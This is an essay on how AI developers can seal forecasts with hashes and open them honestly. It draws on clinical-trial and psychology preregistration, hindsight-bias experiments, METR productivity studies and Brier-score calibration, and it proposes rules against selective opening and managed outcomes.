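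For extra safety, a developer can publish two commitments to the same file from the start, one made with SHA-256 and one with SHA-3, a newer standard with a very different design. To swap the forecast, the developer would then need two records that collide under both functions at once. *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) lists practical collisions for several versions of SHA-3, but only when those versions are cut from 24 rounds to 5.

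## Preventing omitted forecasts, selective opening and managed outcomes

A developer can mislead people by sealing many forecasts and revealing only the most accurate one. For example, five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. If the developer seals a separate record for each set, one is certain to be right on every question. The developer can then open only that record, which will have a matching hash and a genuine timestamp. The record will look like remarkable foresight, because someone answering by coin toss would have only about a 3% chance of getting all five right.

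A developer could also leave an awkward question out of its record or influence the results to match its forecast, and sealing would not prevent either.

### The World Cup predictions of 2014

A Twitter account appeared to predict the 2014 World Cup final by posting many possible results beforehand and deleting the wrong ones, as screenshots in IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014) showed. The remaining tweets said that Germany would win 1–0 in extra time, that Mario Götze would score, and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. All of this happened, and the account offered it as proof that FIFA, football's governing body, was corrupt. Tens of thousands of people shared the tweets. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) described the method as guessing every outcome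 on a locked account, which strangers can't read, then deleting the wrong guesses and unlocking the account.

In *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) pointed out that Twitter can prove someone made a prediction, but "it can't prove you didn't also make a different one". He allowed two exceptions. A prediction is good evidence if many people shared it before the match, or if it is a single tweet about something wildly improbable, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semifinal.

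Neither exception helps much with sealed forecasts. Nobody can share a hidden forecast in advance, and a computer can easily write enough records to cover improbable results. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds.

The trick is also harder to expose with hashed forecasts. The Twitter account's deleted posts were readable, so a screenshot was enough to expose it, but a screenshot of 31 unopened hashes would show only random-looking characters. The developer also wouldn't have to publish the hashes under its own name. OpenTimestamps would combine them with other users' hashes, so the Bitcoin ledger wouldn't show how many came from one company.

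### Rules for a complete record

A developer could seal many different forecasts and later open only the one that proved right. To prevent this, it can name one public register before sealing anything and declare that only the register's numbered entries count, with one entry per quarter. It could still seal 31 other forecasts elsewhere, but opening one would gain it nothing, because everyone would already know which record was the forecast.

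That rule needs several others to support it, and each has a cost.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory list of questions | Leaving out awkward subjects | The list goes out of date, and developers know what to train for |
| One numbered record per quarter or model | Rival forecasts for the same period | Staff must file even when they have little to say |
| A public count of records | Unnoticed extras and gaps | Competitors may work out the training schedule |
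| An opening date fixed in advance | Waiting for a flattering moment | The company may have to reveal plans that are still sensitive |
| A custodian who can open the record without the developer's consent | Refusing to open it | There is one more place from which it could leak |
| Counting unopened records as failures | Quietly abandoning bad forecasts | An honest company suffers if it loses its nonce |

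Numbering records by quarter is safer than numbering them by model, because a company can argue about what counts as a new model.

A public count of commitments also lets readers allow for luck when they judge a good result. If the answers to five questions were as unpredictable as coin tosses, a developer that sealed four different sets of answers would have a 4 in 32 chance that one was entirely correct. But the count is misleading if one commitment can contain several forecasts. A developer could arrange 32 forecasts in a Merkle tree, publish the root as its only commitment, and later reveal a single branch. The rules should therefore require developers to reveal the whole file behind the hash.

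A custodian should recompute each record's hash on the day it arrives and confirm that the file answers every compulsory question. Otherwise the developer could deposit a file that never matched its commitment, and nobody would find out until it was opened. AI agents that can write to a company's internal systems are another reason to anchor the records outside the company.

Counting an unopened record as a failure means treating it as though it had assigned a 0% chance to whatever happened. This is harsh, but if the penalty for keeping a record closed were milder than the penalty for opening a bad one, a company would keep its bad records closed.

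### The dispute over compulsory opening

Psychology researchers have already argued about whether sealed plans should open automatically. Many preregister their studies, filing a dated plan before they collect data. The Center for Open Science runs a popular site for these plans, the Open Science Framework (OSF), where registrations could once stay private forever. In May 2015 it announced that new registrations could stay private for at most a year.

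Fitneva (2015), in *Re: Important Update to Registrations on OSF*, replied that a study of four-year-olds can take more than a year because too few live nearby, and that her colleagues feared rivals would take their ideas. Chris Chambers, another psychologist in the discussion, was planning a four-year study of about 50,000 people who must not learn its hypotheses. Rebecca Willén's supervisors had agreed to register only because she promised that the plan could stay private. Two weeks later the Center settled on a limit of four years.

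Chambers suggested a compromise that would suit AI developers. Researchers could choose any opening date and postpone it later, but the public entry would show the original date, every change and the reason for it. A developer might well need to delay an opening once because of a security problem, but a fourth delay would make readers suspicious.

OSF's *Account and Security FAQ's* still gives four years as the limit. Researchers can also withdraw a plan without giving a reason. According to *Withdraw a Registration*, this removes the contents but leaves the title and the contributors' names. A developer with the same right could withdraw every forecast that failed, although the public count would show how many it had withdrawn.

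AsPredicted, a rival site, lets plans stay private forever. *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* quotes the site's explanation that compulsory opening "makes pre-registering less appealing to authors", so fewer would do it. According to Data Colada, a blog by the site's founders, AsPredicted is meant to prevent p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant), not to bring unpublished studies to light.

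That choice is reasonable for comparing one article with its plan, which a reader can do even if the researcher's other plans stay hidden. It would not work for checking a company's calibration, which depends on all of its forecasts, because leaving out a few failed forecasts can make a poor forecaster look good.

### What happened with clinical trials

Medicine has tried most of these rules. When researchers register a trial, they state the outcomes they will measure, such as survival after a year. In the United States, many trials must report results within a year of finishing. A 2007 law allows fines for failing to do so, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott.

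The US Food and Drug Administration found that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under this rule and were past their deadline had no results in the registry. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials, on 30 March 2026 (FDA, 2026). Enforcement has been light. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight formal notices, the earliest dated one from April 2021, and no fines.

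Trials that do report results often depart from their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with the plan or registry entry from before the trial. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes, the ones a trial is mainly meant to test, and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new. The team counted openly declared changes as correct, so the shortfalls reflect only undisclosed changes.

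The team then wrote to the journals about the 58 trials that needed correcting. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke.

Larger studies also show that the problem is common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles, nearly all about medicine, and estimated that 29–37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in their primary outcomes and 50–75% had at least one in their secondary outcomes. These figures include some disclosed changes, because many of the articles did not separate them from undisclosed ones.

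Researchers sometimes change a clinical trial's pre-specified outcomes in ways familiar from forecasting disputes. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of gastroenterology journals, found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials. The most common, in 32 trials, was measuring the outcome at a different time, much like moving a forecast's deadline. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that 70% of 544 registered trials had reported results in any form. In about 27% of the 466 journal articles from these trials, the primary outcomes did not match the registry at all, and only four articles gave a specific reason for a mismatch.

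A public record does little unless somebody compares it with the results, which journals rarely do. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, an article on sports science, cites a study of 201 preregistered articles with public peer reviews. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan, and 10% discussed how it related to the article. The 2023 review included only one trial of sending reviewers the registration details, and doing so did not help.

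AI forecasts would at least be easier to check than trials, because there would be few of them. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. If ten developers each filed one record a quarter, there would be 40 a year, and one person working full-time could check them all in about seven weeks, even at seven hours each.

### Preregistration in psychology and economics

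Psychologists also stray from their plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added an unplanned one, and 18% reversed the direction of a prediction.

It is less clear whether preregistration reduces bias despite these lapses. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The two groups were about equally likely to report significant results and had similar effect sizes, so preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with an average of 960 participants compared with 537.

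Other comparisons are more favourable. *Preregistration in practice* describes three in which preregistered studies reported fewer positive results. The largest gap was for registered reports, 44% of which reported positive results, against 96% of ordinary articles. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish whatever they find, so they have no reason to hide a failure. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. Still, registered reports are the closest parallel to forecasts that will be opened on a fixed date whatever the outcome, and they suggest that such a rule could reveal many more failed forecasts.

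In economics, the level of detail in a preregistration seems to matter most. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials. Researchers had registered 83 of the studies in advance, but only 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan. Registration alone showed no benefit, while studies with a detailed plan showed less sign of p-hacking and of journals favouring significant results. This supports wording sealed forecasts precisely.

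A compulsory question list might not work as well as the detailed plans that some economists chose to write. Those economists may have been more careful to begin with, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made such plans mandatory. A developer forced to answer twenty questions could answer them all with little thought.

Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues examined more than 5,000 hypotheses from 318 registered economics studies and found public results for only 42% of the hypotheses eight to nine years later. About two thirds of those results were null, meaning the study found no significant effect. This is some evidence that researchers were not mainly hiding disappointing results, although nulls could be even more common among the missing ones. The project also ran an experiment to test whether results were missing because researchers lacked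 awareness, engagement or resources. According to its *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026), the stronger intervention helped explain about 28% of the missing results.

The FDA's commissioner, by contrast, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Both explanations could be true in different cases, and an outsider usually can't tell which applies. If unopened forecasts count as failures, nobody has to prove a motive. A company that forgot to open its forecast gets the same score as one that hid it, so companies have a reason to set reminders.

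### How a developer can influence the result

Unlike a meteorologist, an AI developer can influence the outcomes it forecasts, because it builds the systems involved. Even complete, promptly opened records can therefore make the developer look better at forecasting than it is.

The simplest way to manage an outcome is to train towards the forecast. Suppose staff predict that the next model will solve 60% of a programming test, but the model is stuck at 55%. The company can add practice problems that resemble the test until the model reaches 60%. It may do this without intending to cheat, because a forecast easily becomes a target. The result then shows that the company can reach a chosen score, but gives little evidence of whether it understood what its original plan would produce.

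A developer can also influence whether a model counts as a capability jump by choosing when to release it. In the specimen record, the threshold for a jump rises by one point about every 26 days. If only the public release date counted, a model with a score of 187 would be a jump if released on 9 May 2027, when the threshold is 185.9, but not a month later, when the threshold is 187.1. The specimen record therefore also mentions first internal use. It should specify that the earlier of the two dates counts, and an outsider should check the company's access logs.

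Repeated testing can produce a pass by luck. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls the scientific version of this "infinite re-experimenting", and uses "overissuing" for sealing many forecasts and opening the best. The record should say that the first complete run counts, and the developer should list every run.

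Weak testing can make low forecasts look accurate. Someone who gives a model too little time or a badly written prompt may miss a dangerous ability that it has. Staff who had put the chance of that ability at 8% would then look well informed. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer this result, since finding a dangerous ability can delay a release.

In the specimen record, the question about biological attacks is void if the outside laboratory cannot run the study, so the company could cancel an embarrassing question by refusing to supply the model without its safeguards. A better rule would void a question only for reasons beyond the developer's control, and count such a refusal as a failed forecast.

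Vague wording gives a developer another way out, which is why the resolution rule should name a judge from outside the company.

Some influence on outcomes is welcome, however. If staff give a dangerous ability a 40% chance and the company responds by changing the training data, the ability may never appear. The forecast then looks too high because someone acted on it. Forecasters can state the training plan they are assuming, and the company can keep a dated list of later changes, so that readers can set aside questions that a safety measure affected. Without that list, a company could explain any missed forecast as a danger it had averted.

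### Independent tests with sealed settings

Yamada proposes having laboratories with no stake in the result repeat scientific experiments. The journal would choose the laboratory and hide the original researchers' names from it. For AI, a body other than the developer could choose the tester, and the sealed record could name that tester. Otherwise a company could hire several testers and cite only the most convenient result.

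The tester can seal its own plans in the same way as the forecast:

1. Before training starts, the tester writes new problems and fixes the prompts, the computing budget and the scoring method.
2. It tries the problems on older models to measure their difficulty.
3. It publishes a commitment to the problems and settings without revealing them.
4. When the model is ready, it runs the test once and publishes the result.
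5. It reveals the problems and settings, so that anyone can check them against the commitment.

The developer cannot train on problems it has never seen, and the tester cannot adjust the settings after seeing a score. Sealing the forecast also keeps the tester from leaning towards the developer's prediction, even unconsciously, because the tester doesn't know what it is.

Secret problems can also reveal whether a developer trained for a public test. Suppose older models do equally well on 200 public problems and 200 secret ones, but the new model solves 70% of the public problems and 52% of the secret ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even 10 points, so an 18-point gap strongly suggests that the model's training favoured the public problems. The company may have trained on them by accident, since copies circulate online. Either way, the secret score is the better one for settling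 the forecast.

These tests cost more than a company's own. The tester has to write new problems for each round, because problems that have been revealed can't be reused as secret tests. It also needs access before the release, sometimes to a version without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to get the model's best performance. A hurried outside test could miss a dangerous ability just as a weak internal one could. If the outside and internal results disagree, the record should keep both, and the rule should specify in advance which one counts.

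A forecast about the company's own decision cannot be independent of the company, whoever does the testing. The fifth question in the specimen record is whether the company will release the model or use it for its own research, which management can decide in a single meeting. Such questions are useful for planning, but their results should be counted separately from forecasts of what a model can do.

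## Opening the record so that it corrects memory

Even if a custodian keeps a forecast safe for a year and publishes it on the promised day, staff may never read it. They will then go on believing their own version of what they expected, as the students did in 1972. The opening can correct memory only if the forecasters take part in it. Psychologists have tested several ways of helping people recover what they used to think.

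### Warnings, written reasons and old notes

The easiest remedy would be a warning at the start of the meeting. *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976) tested one on 109 people. They saw general-knowledge questions with the correct answers circled and estimated the probability they would have given each answer if nobody had told them. One group got only these instructions. Fischhoff urged another group to work hard because their answers were extremely important. A third group read about the bias, saw an example and got advice on how to avoid it.

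People who hadn't seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 52.6%. Among those who had seen them, the group with no extra instructions claimed they would have given 62.2%, the group told to work hard claimed 61.8%, and the group warned about the bias claimed 63.1%. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) cites several later studies in which warnings also failed.

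Part of Fischhoff's advice was to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right. This general advice had no effect, but requiring people to write down reasons has worked. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses, and made some of them write down a reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Those who wrote reasons were less likely to show hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs also conclude that getting people to consider other causal explanations can reduce the bias. A form that requires a written reason may work better than advice because people can easily agree with advice and then forget it.

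For a developer, the most relevant remedy is to give people back the notes they wrote before they knew the outcome. Davies (1987) tested this in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective* and found that it reduced the bias. A sealed record that contains each forecaster's reasons can serve as such notes. Asking forecasters for a reason when they make a forecast can also help directly, because it makes the forecast easier to remember.

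Bernstein and colleagues describe how telling people that the answer they had learned was wrong removed the bias altogether. A developer can't do this when the result is genuine, but the finding is still encouraging because it suggests that the earlier judgement often survives in memory.

In another of Fischhoff's 1976 experiments, people answered questions, spent about an hour on other tasks, and then tried to recall the probabilities they had given. Those who had since learned the answers recalled about 53% of their numbers exactly, compared with 66% for those who had not. When people who had learned the answers misremembered, 72% of their errors gave the correct answer a higher probability than they had originally given it. The rise averaged about 18 points where the original number was below 50%, and almost nothing where it was higher. For example, people had put the chance that Aladdin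 was Chinese at 13%, but after learning that this was correct, they remembered saying 25%.

Fischhoff points out that people can form a false memory of their original answer only if they have forgotten it. Showing forecasters their old number therefore corrects the false memory for as long as they remember what they saw. Forecasters can still refresh their memory while the record is sealed, since they can keep a private copy and reread it every month.

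### What failed founders remembered

Most of these experiments used students and questions that meant little to them. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, studied 198 people with much more at stake, who had tried to start a business and later gave up. They came from a US survey that had contacted about 60,000 people to find some who were starting a business. Of the 198, 92% had put in their own money and 41% had at some point worked on the business full-time.

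While they were still trying, the founders put the chance that the business would be operating in five years at 77.3% on average. When asked after giving up how likely success had seemed when they first got involved, they answered 58.8% on average. The median fell from 80% to 50%. The drop was similar among the students in 1972. On the line fitted to their memories of events that did not happen, a forecast of 77% would be remembered as about 56%.

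The founders' memories also erred in both directions, by about 30 percentage points on average. The correlation between their original and remembered forecasts was only 0.15, so a researcher could have inferred almost nothing about a founder's original forecast from the remembered one.

Some of the fall may have other causes, because the two questions were different. Staying open for five years is harder than opening at all, so founders with perfect memories should have given a higher number the second time, and the true bias could be larger than 18.5 points. But the timing of the questions could have made the bias look larger than it was. A founder who started at 60% and had grown more confident by the first interview might have said 80% then, and later recalled the 60% correctly. Cassar and Craig argue that a change in confidence before the first interview would only hide the bias, but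 that is true only if founders had become less confident.

The study also covered only founders who failed. Since their first answers were high and their memories were noisy, even random forgetting would tend to pull the average down. Including founders who succeeded would have provided a check, because hindsight could not explain the drop if they also remembered about 59%.

Despite these doubts, the study shows why hindsight bias matters outside the laboratory. After giving up, 86% of the founders thought another attempt would have a better chance, and 39% said they would most certainly make one. A founder who remembers being realistic has little reason to correct for optimism. Cassar and Craig suggest that this helps explain why people keep starting businesses after failures, although they did not test the connection.

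The bias did not clearly vary with founders' age, business experience or the time between interviews, which was always at least 11 months. Founders with postgraduate education showed less bias, which is mildly encouraging for companies that employ many people with doctorates.

Hospital case conferences resemble the review meetings that companies hold after a launch. A speaker presents a difficult past case to other doctors and then reveals the diagnosis. *Hindsight*, a set of online notes, describes a study by Dawson and colleagues of eight such conferences. Some doctors estimated the probability of each diagnosis before hearing the answer, and others did so afterwards. Those who knew the answer rated the correct diagnosis about 12 points more likely on average, except for the most experienced doctors judging the hardest cases. These conferences are meant to teach, but a doctor who thinks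 the case was easy will learn less from it. A developer's staff could avoid this by writing down their guesses before anyone presents the results.

### Staff, stories and edited documents

A company's "organisational memory" consists of what current staff remember and what the files contain, and both can change without anyone lying.

When forecasters leave, their colleagues have to reconstruct what they thought. New employees have no forecast to remember, and the 1972 students who had never made one gave answers about as biased as everyone else's. Long service doesn't seem to help either. In a 1992 field study by Golden, cited by Cassar and Craig, people's years with an organisation made no difference to how well they recalled its past.

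Retelling an outcome probably makes hindsight bias worse. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Wood in which the bias was larger when people received the correct answer three times instead of once. Staff at an AI developer hear about a successful model far more than three times. The same review reports that the bias was smaller a week after people learned an answer than immediately afterwards, perhaps because they had begun to forget it, but staff are unlikely to forget how their company's last model turned out.

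Launch announcements add explanations, which seem to contribute more to hindsight bias than the bare result does. In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim that Bernstein and colleagues describe, people read about a fictional battle and learned who had won, along with one further fact. When that fact helped explain the victory, such as the winners' better discipline, they thought that someone who didn't know the result would have found it likely. An irrelevant fact, such as the direction an army marched, produced no bias, and a fact that favoured the losers reversed the bias. Launch announcements are full of facts that explain success, such as a new training method or a larger computing budget, and usually give little space to the doubts staff had beforehand. Roese and Vohs say that new tools for visualising data may increase hindsight bias. A smooth curve leading up to the new model's score could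 have this effect, though there seems to be no experiment on launch announcements.

Editing can also remove the evidence people would need to check a story. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually open example. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the public account is incomplete.

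The assessment also shows how an imprecise result can let people misremember their forecasts as correct. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. But the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and it was 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Unless they had written down their forecasts beforehand, an employee who had expected almost no acceleration and one who had expected the pace to triple could both look back and feel that they had been about right.

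### A recall test before the opening

A developer can find out how far its staff's memories have shifted by repeating the 1972 experiment on a small scale. It has to do this before opening the record, because once staff have seen the record, their answers will no longer come from memory alone.

1. Shortly before the opening date, an organiser from outside the forecasting team gives each forecaster the original questions in a new order, without the probabilities.
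2. Working alone and without files, each forecaster writes down the probabilities they remember giving. They also mark which ones they remember and which they are reconstructing.
3. The organiser collects these answers, then asks what each forecaster thinks happened: yes, no or "I don't know".
4. The custodian opens the record, and someone checks it against the published hash.
5. Each forecaster sees their original number and reasons next to the remembered number and the official result.
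6. Before any discussion, each forecaster writes down one reason why the opposite result had been plausible.

In the fifth step, the organiser returns people's own notes, as Davies did. The sixth step is adapted from Arkes. The organiser should not excuse people who are sure they remember, because the largest shift in Salmen and colleagues' experiment was among those who claimed exact memory. Managers should see only the group's results, since employees whose memory could affect their pay would have good reason to look up the answers.

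The size of the error for one forecast can be written as

*shift* = (remembered − recorded) / (outcome − recorded)

where all three are percentages, and the outcome is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster recorded 20%, the event happened, and the forecaster later remembers 61%. The shift is (61 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 41/80, or about 0.51, so the memory has moved about half of the way to certainty. A shift of 0 means perfect recall, and a negative shift means that the memory moved away from the outcome.

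Developers who want to measure how a forecaster's memory has shifted should use the outcome the forecaster *believes* happened, as in 1972. Someone who wrongly thinks that the model failed a test will remember their forecast as closer to predicting failure than it was. Developers should use the official result to judge the forecast itself.

Shifts for single questions can mislead when the forecast was already close to the outcome. The table shows an invented employee whose forecasts matched the staff medians in the specimen record and who is right about what happened.

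| Question | Recorded | Remembered | Happened? | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability jump | 12% | 40% | Yes | 0.32 |
| 2. Programming test | 55% | 70% | Yes | 0.33 |
| 3. Lower pretraining loss | 70% | 60% | No | 0.14 |
| 4. Help with a biological attack | 8% | 10% | No | −0.25 |
| 5. Release or internal use | 88% | 90% | Yes | 0.17 |

The average of the five shifts is 0.14, but a trivial two-point slip on question 4 lowers it considerably. A better measure divides the sum of the movements towards the outcomes (28 + 15 + 10 − 2 + 2 = 53) by the total distance available (88 + 45 + 70 + 8 + 12 = 223), which gives 0.24. This method also works when a forecast gave 100% to an event that happened, a case in which the formula would divide by zero.

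### Comparisons that the test needs

A positive shift can come from forgetting alone. Suppose an employee remembers none of their forecasts and writes 50% for every question. If an event they had forecast at 20% happened, the shift is 30/80, or 0.38, which looks like hindsight bias. If it did not happen, the shift is 30/−20, or −1.5. A test that included only surprising events that happened would therefore show bias in someone who was just guessing.

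The remedy is to compare forecasts that started at the same number but had different outcomes. In the 1972 data, a 20% forecast was remembered as about 61% if the event happened and about 20% if it did not. Guessing would affect both figures equally, so the 41-point gap is a better estimate of the effect of knowing the outcome. Cassar and Craig could not make this comparison because their data included no successful founders.

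Another way to separate forgetting from hindsight is to ask a random half of the forecasters to recall their forecasts just before the results arrive, and the rest afterwards. Fischhoff included a group like the first in 1976. Among people who had not learned the answers, 40 errors made them look better informed than they had been and 46 made them look worse. Among those who had learned the answers, 52 of 79 errors made them look better informed.

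The test also needs people who never made a forecast. The organiser gives them the January training plan and asks what probabilities they would have written then. Suppose the staff's recorded median was 20%, they now remember 25%, and the others say they would have written 60%. Making a forecast would then seem to have protected the staff's memories. If the staff also remembered 60%, forecasting would seem to have made no difference. A company can choose at random who makes a forecast, which would make the comparison fairer than the one in 1972.

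A company would need to combine the results of many rounds before it could say anything precise about its staff. If seven forecasters answer five questions, one round produces 35 memories, but these concern only five outcomes, several of which depend on the same model.

By then, the staff will expect the test, and an employee who knows that the organiser will return in December can easily memorise five numbers. Memorising them would spoil the measurement, although it would partly achieve the company's aim of having staff who know what they predicted. But a memorised number may not change the stories people tell in meetings.

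The organiser can make memorising harder by running the test in randomly chosen quarters, or by asking about a few questions from a long list. It also helps to ask about recorded details that nobody thinks to memorise, such as the reasons forecasters gave or how many of their colleagues put the chance of a jump above 20%.

### METR's trial of AI tools

The forecasters discussed so far at least knew roughly what had happened, but a trial by METR shows what can go wrong when forecasters don't. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmers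 could use AI.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, that means they expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119.

This result shows that the programmers misjudged the outcome, though people sometimes cite it as a case of misremembered expectations. The final survey asked how much AI had changed the time they took, not what they had predicted, so they may have remembered their forecasts perfectly. Hindsight bias would have led them to remember expecting the slowdown, but only if they had known about it. The outline for the exit interviews included a question about what effect they had expected before the study. Comparing the answers with the written forecasts could have tested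 their memories, but the interviews were informal and the interviewers did not ask everyone every question.

This danger differs from hindsight bias, and a developer cannot remove it by opening a sealed record. If the programmers had compared their recorded prediction of 24% with their own impression of 20%, they would have thought they had forecast well. They also needed the measured times. The official result in a recall test should likewise come from a measurement that does not depend on the forecasters' impressions.

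Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict the trial's result while it was still running and the researchers did not yet know the result themselves. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Without these forecasts, many readers would probably have found the slowdown obvious. In 2019, the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers routinely collect such forecasts. They argued that the forecasts show how surprising a result is, and can make a finding of no effect more interesting if experts had predicted a large effect. A developer could ask outside experts for forecasts about its next model, and would then know whether a result that surprised its own staff had surprised the outside experts too.

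The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this trial had given an unreliable signal. According to METR (2026), the estimated change in time taken with AI was −18% for the returning programmers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said that they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. These were likely the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed programmers up materially.

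The programmers' forecasts in the second trial also seem to have been somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. A manager therefore could not assume from the first trial alone that staff who expect AI to help are mistaken.

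METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents people from holding back the work they would rather do with AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI. But it gives forecasters a fixed task and a measured time, and a developer could seal a prediction of how long that task will take with the next model before its staff try it.

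## Scoring the forecasts for overconfidence

Once a developer has opened its record and settled each question, it can work out how good the forecasts were. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability as a fraction, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

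Misremembering a forecast can greatly change its score. A 20% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Based on the line fitted to the 1972 students' answers, people would remember that forecast as about 61%, which scores about 0.15. The table applies the same calculation to the invented employee from the recall test.

| Question | Happened? | Recorded | Score | Remembered | Score |
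|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability jump | Yes | 12% | 0.77 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2. Programming test | Yes | 55% | 0.20 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3. Lower pretraining loss | No | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4. Help with a biological attack | No | 8% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5. Release or internal use | Yes | 88% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.17 |

The recorded forecasts scored worse than answering 50% every time would have, while the remembered ones scored clearly better. But about half of the recorded forecasts' total score comes from the question about the capability jump, so a different outcome on that question would have changed the conclusion.

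### Calibration tables

An average score doesn't show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. To find out, a developer can group its forecasts by the probability it gave and count how often the events in each group happened. The next table does this for two invented developers with 50 forecasts each. Every question is about whether a model will reach some level of ability, so "yes" always means more progress.

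| Probability given | Number of forecasts | Developer A: happened | Developer B: happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Developer A was overconfident. Its low probabilities were too low and its high ones too high, but these errors cancelled out. Its forecasts implied 25 events and 25 happened, so it neither overestimated nor underestimated progress overall. Developer B's forecasts also implied 25 events, but 34 happened. It underestimated progress, and its 70% and 90% forecasts were too low.

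Developer A's average score is exactly 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, even though its forecasts contained information. Events it called 90% likely happened more than twice as often as those it called 10% likely. If it had said 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% instead, it would have scored 0.23.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Most of the recent forecasts about AI have erred in the same direction as Developer B's. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

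Todd's own forecasts were also too low. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. But the best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

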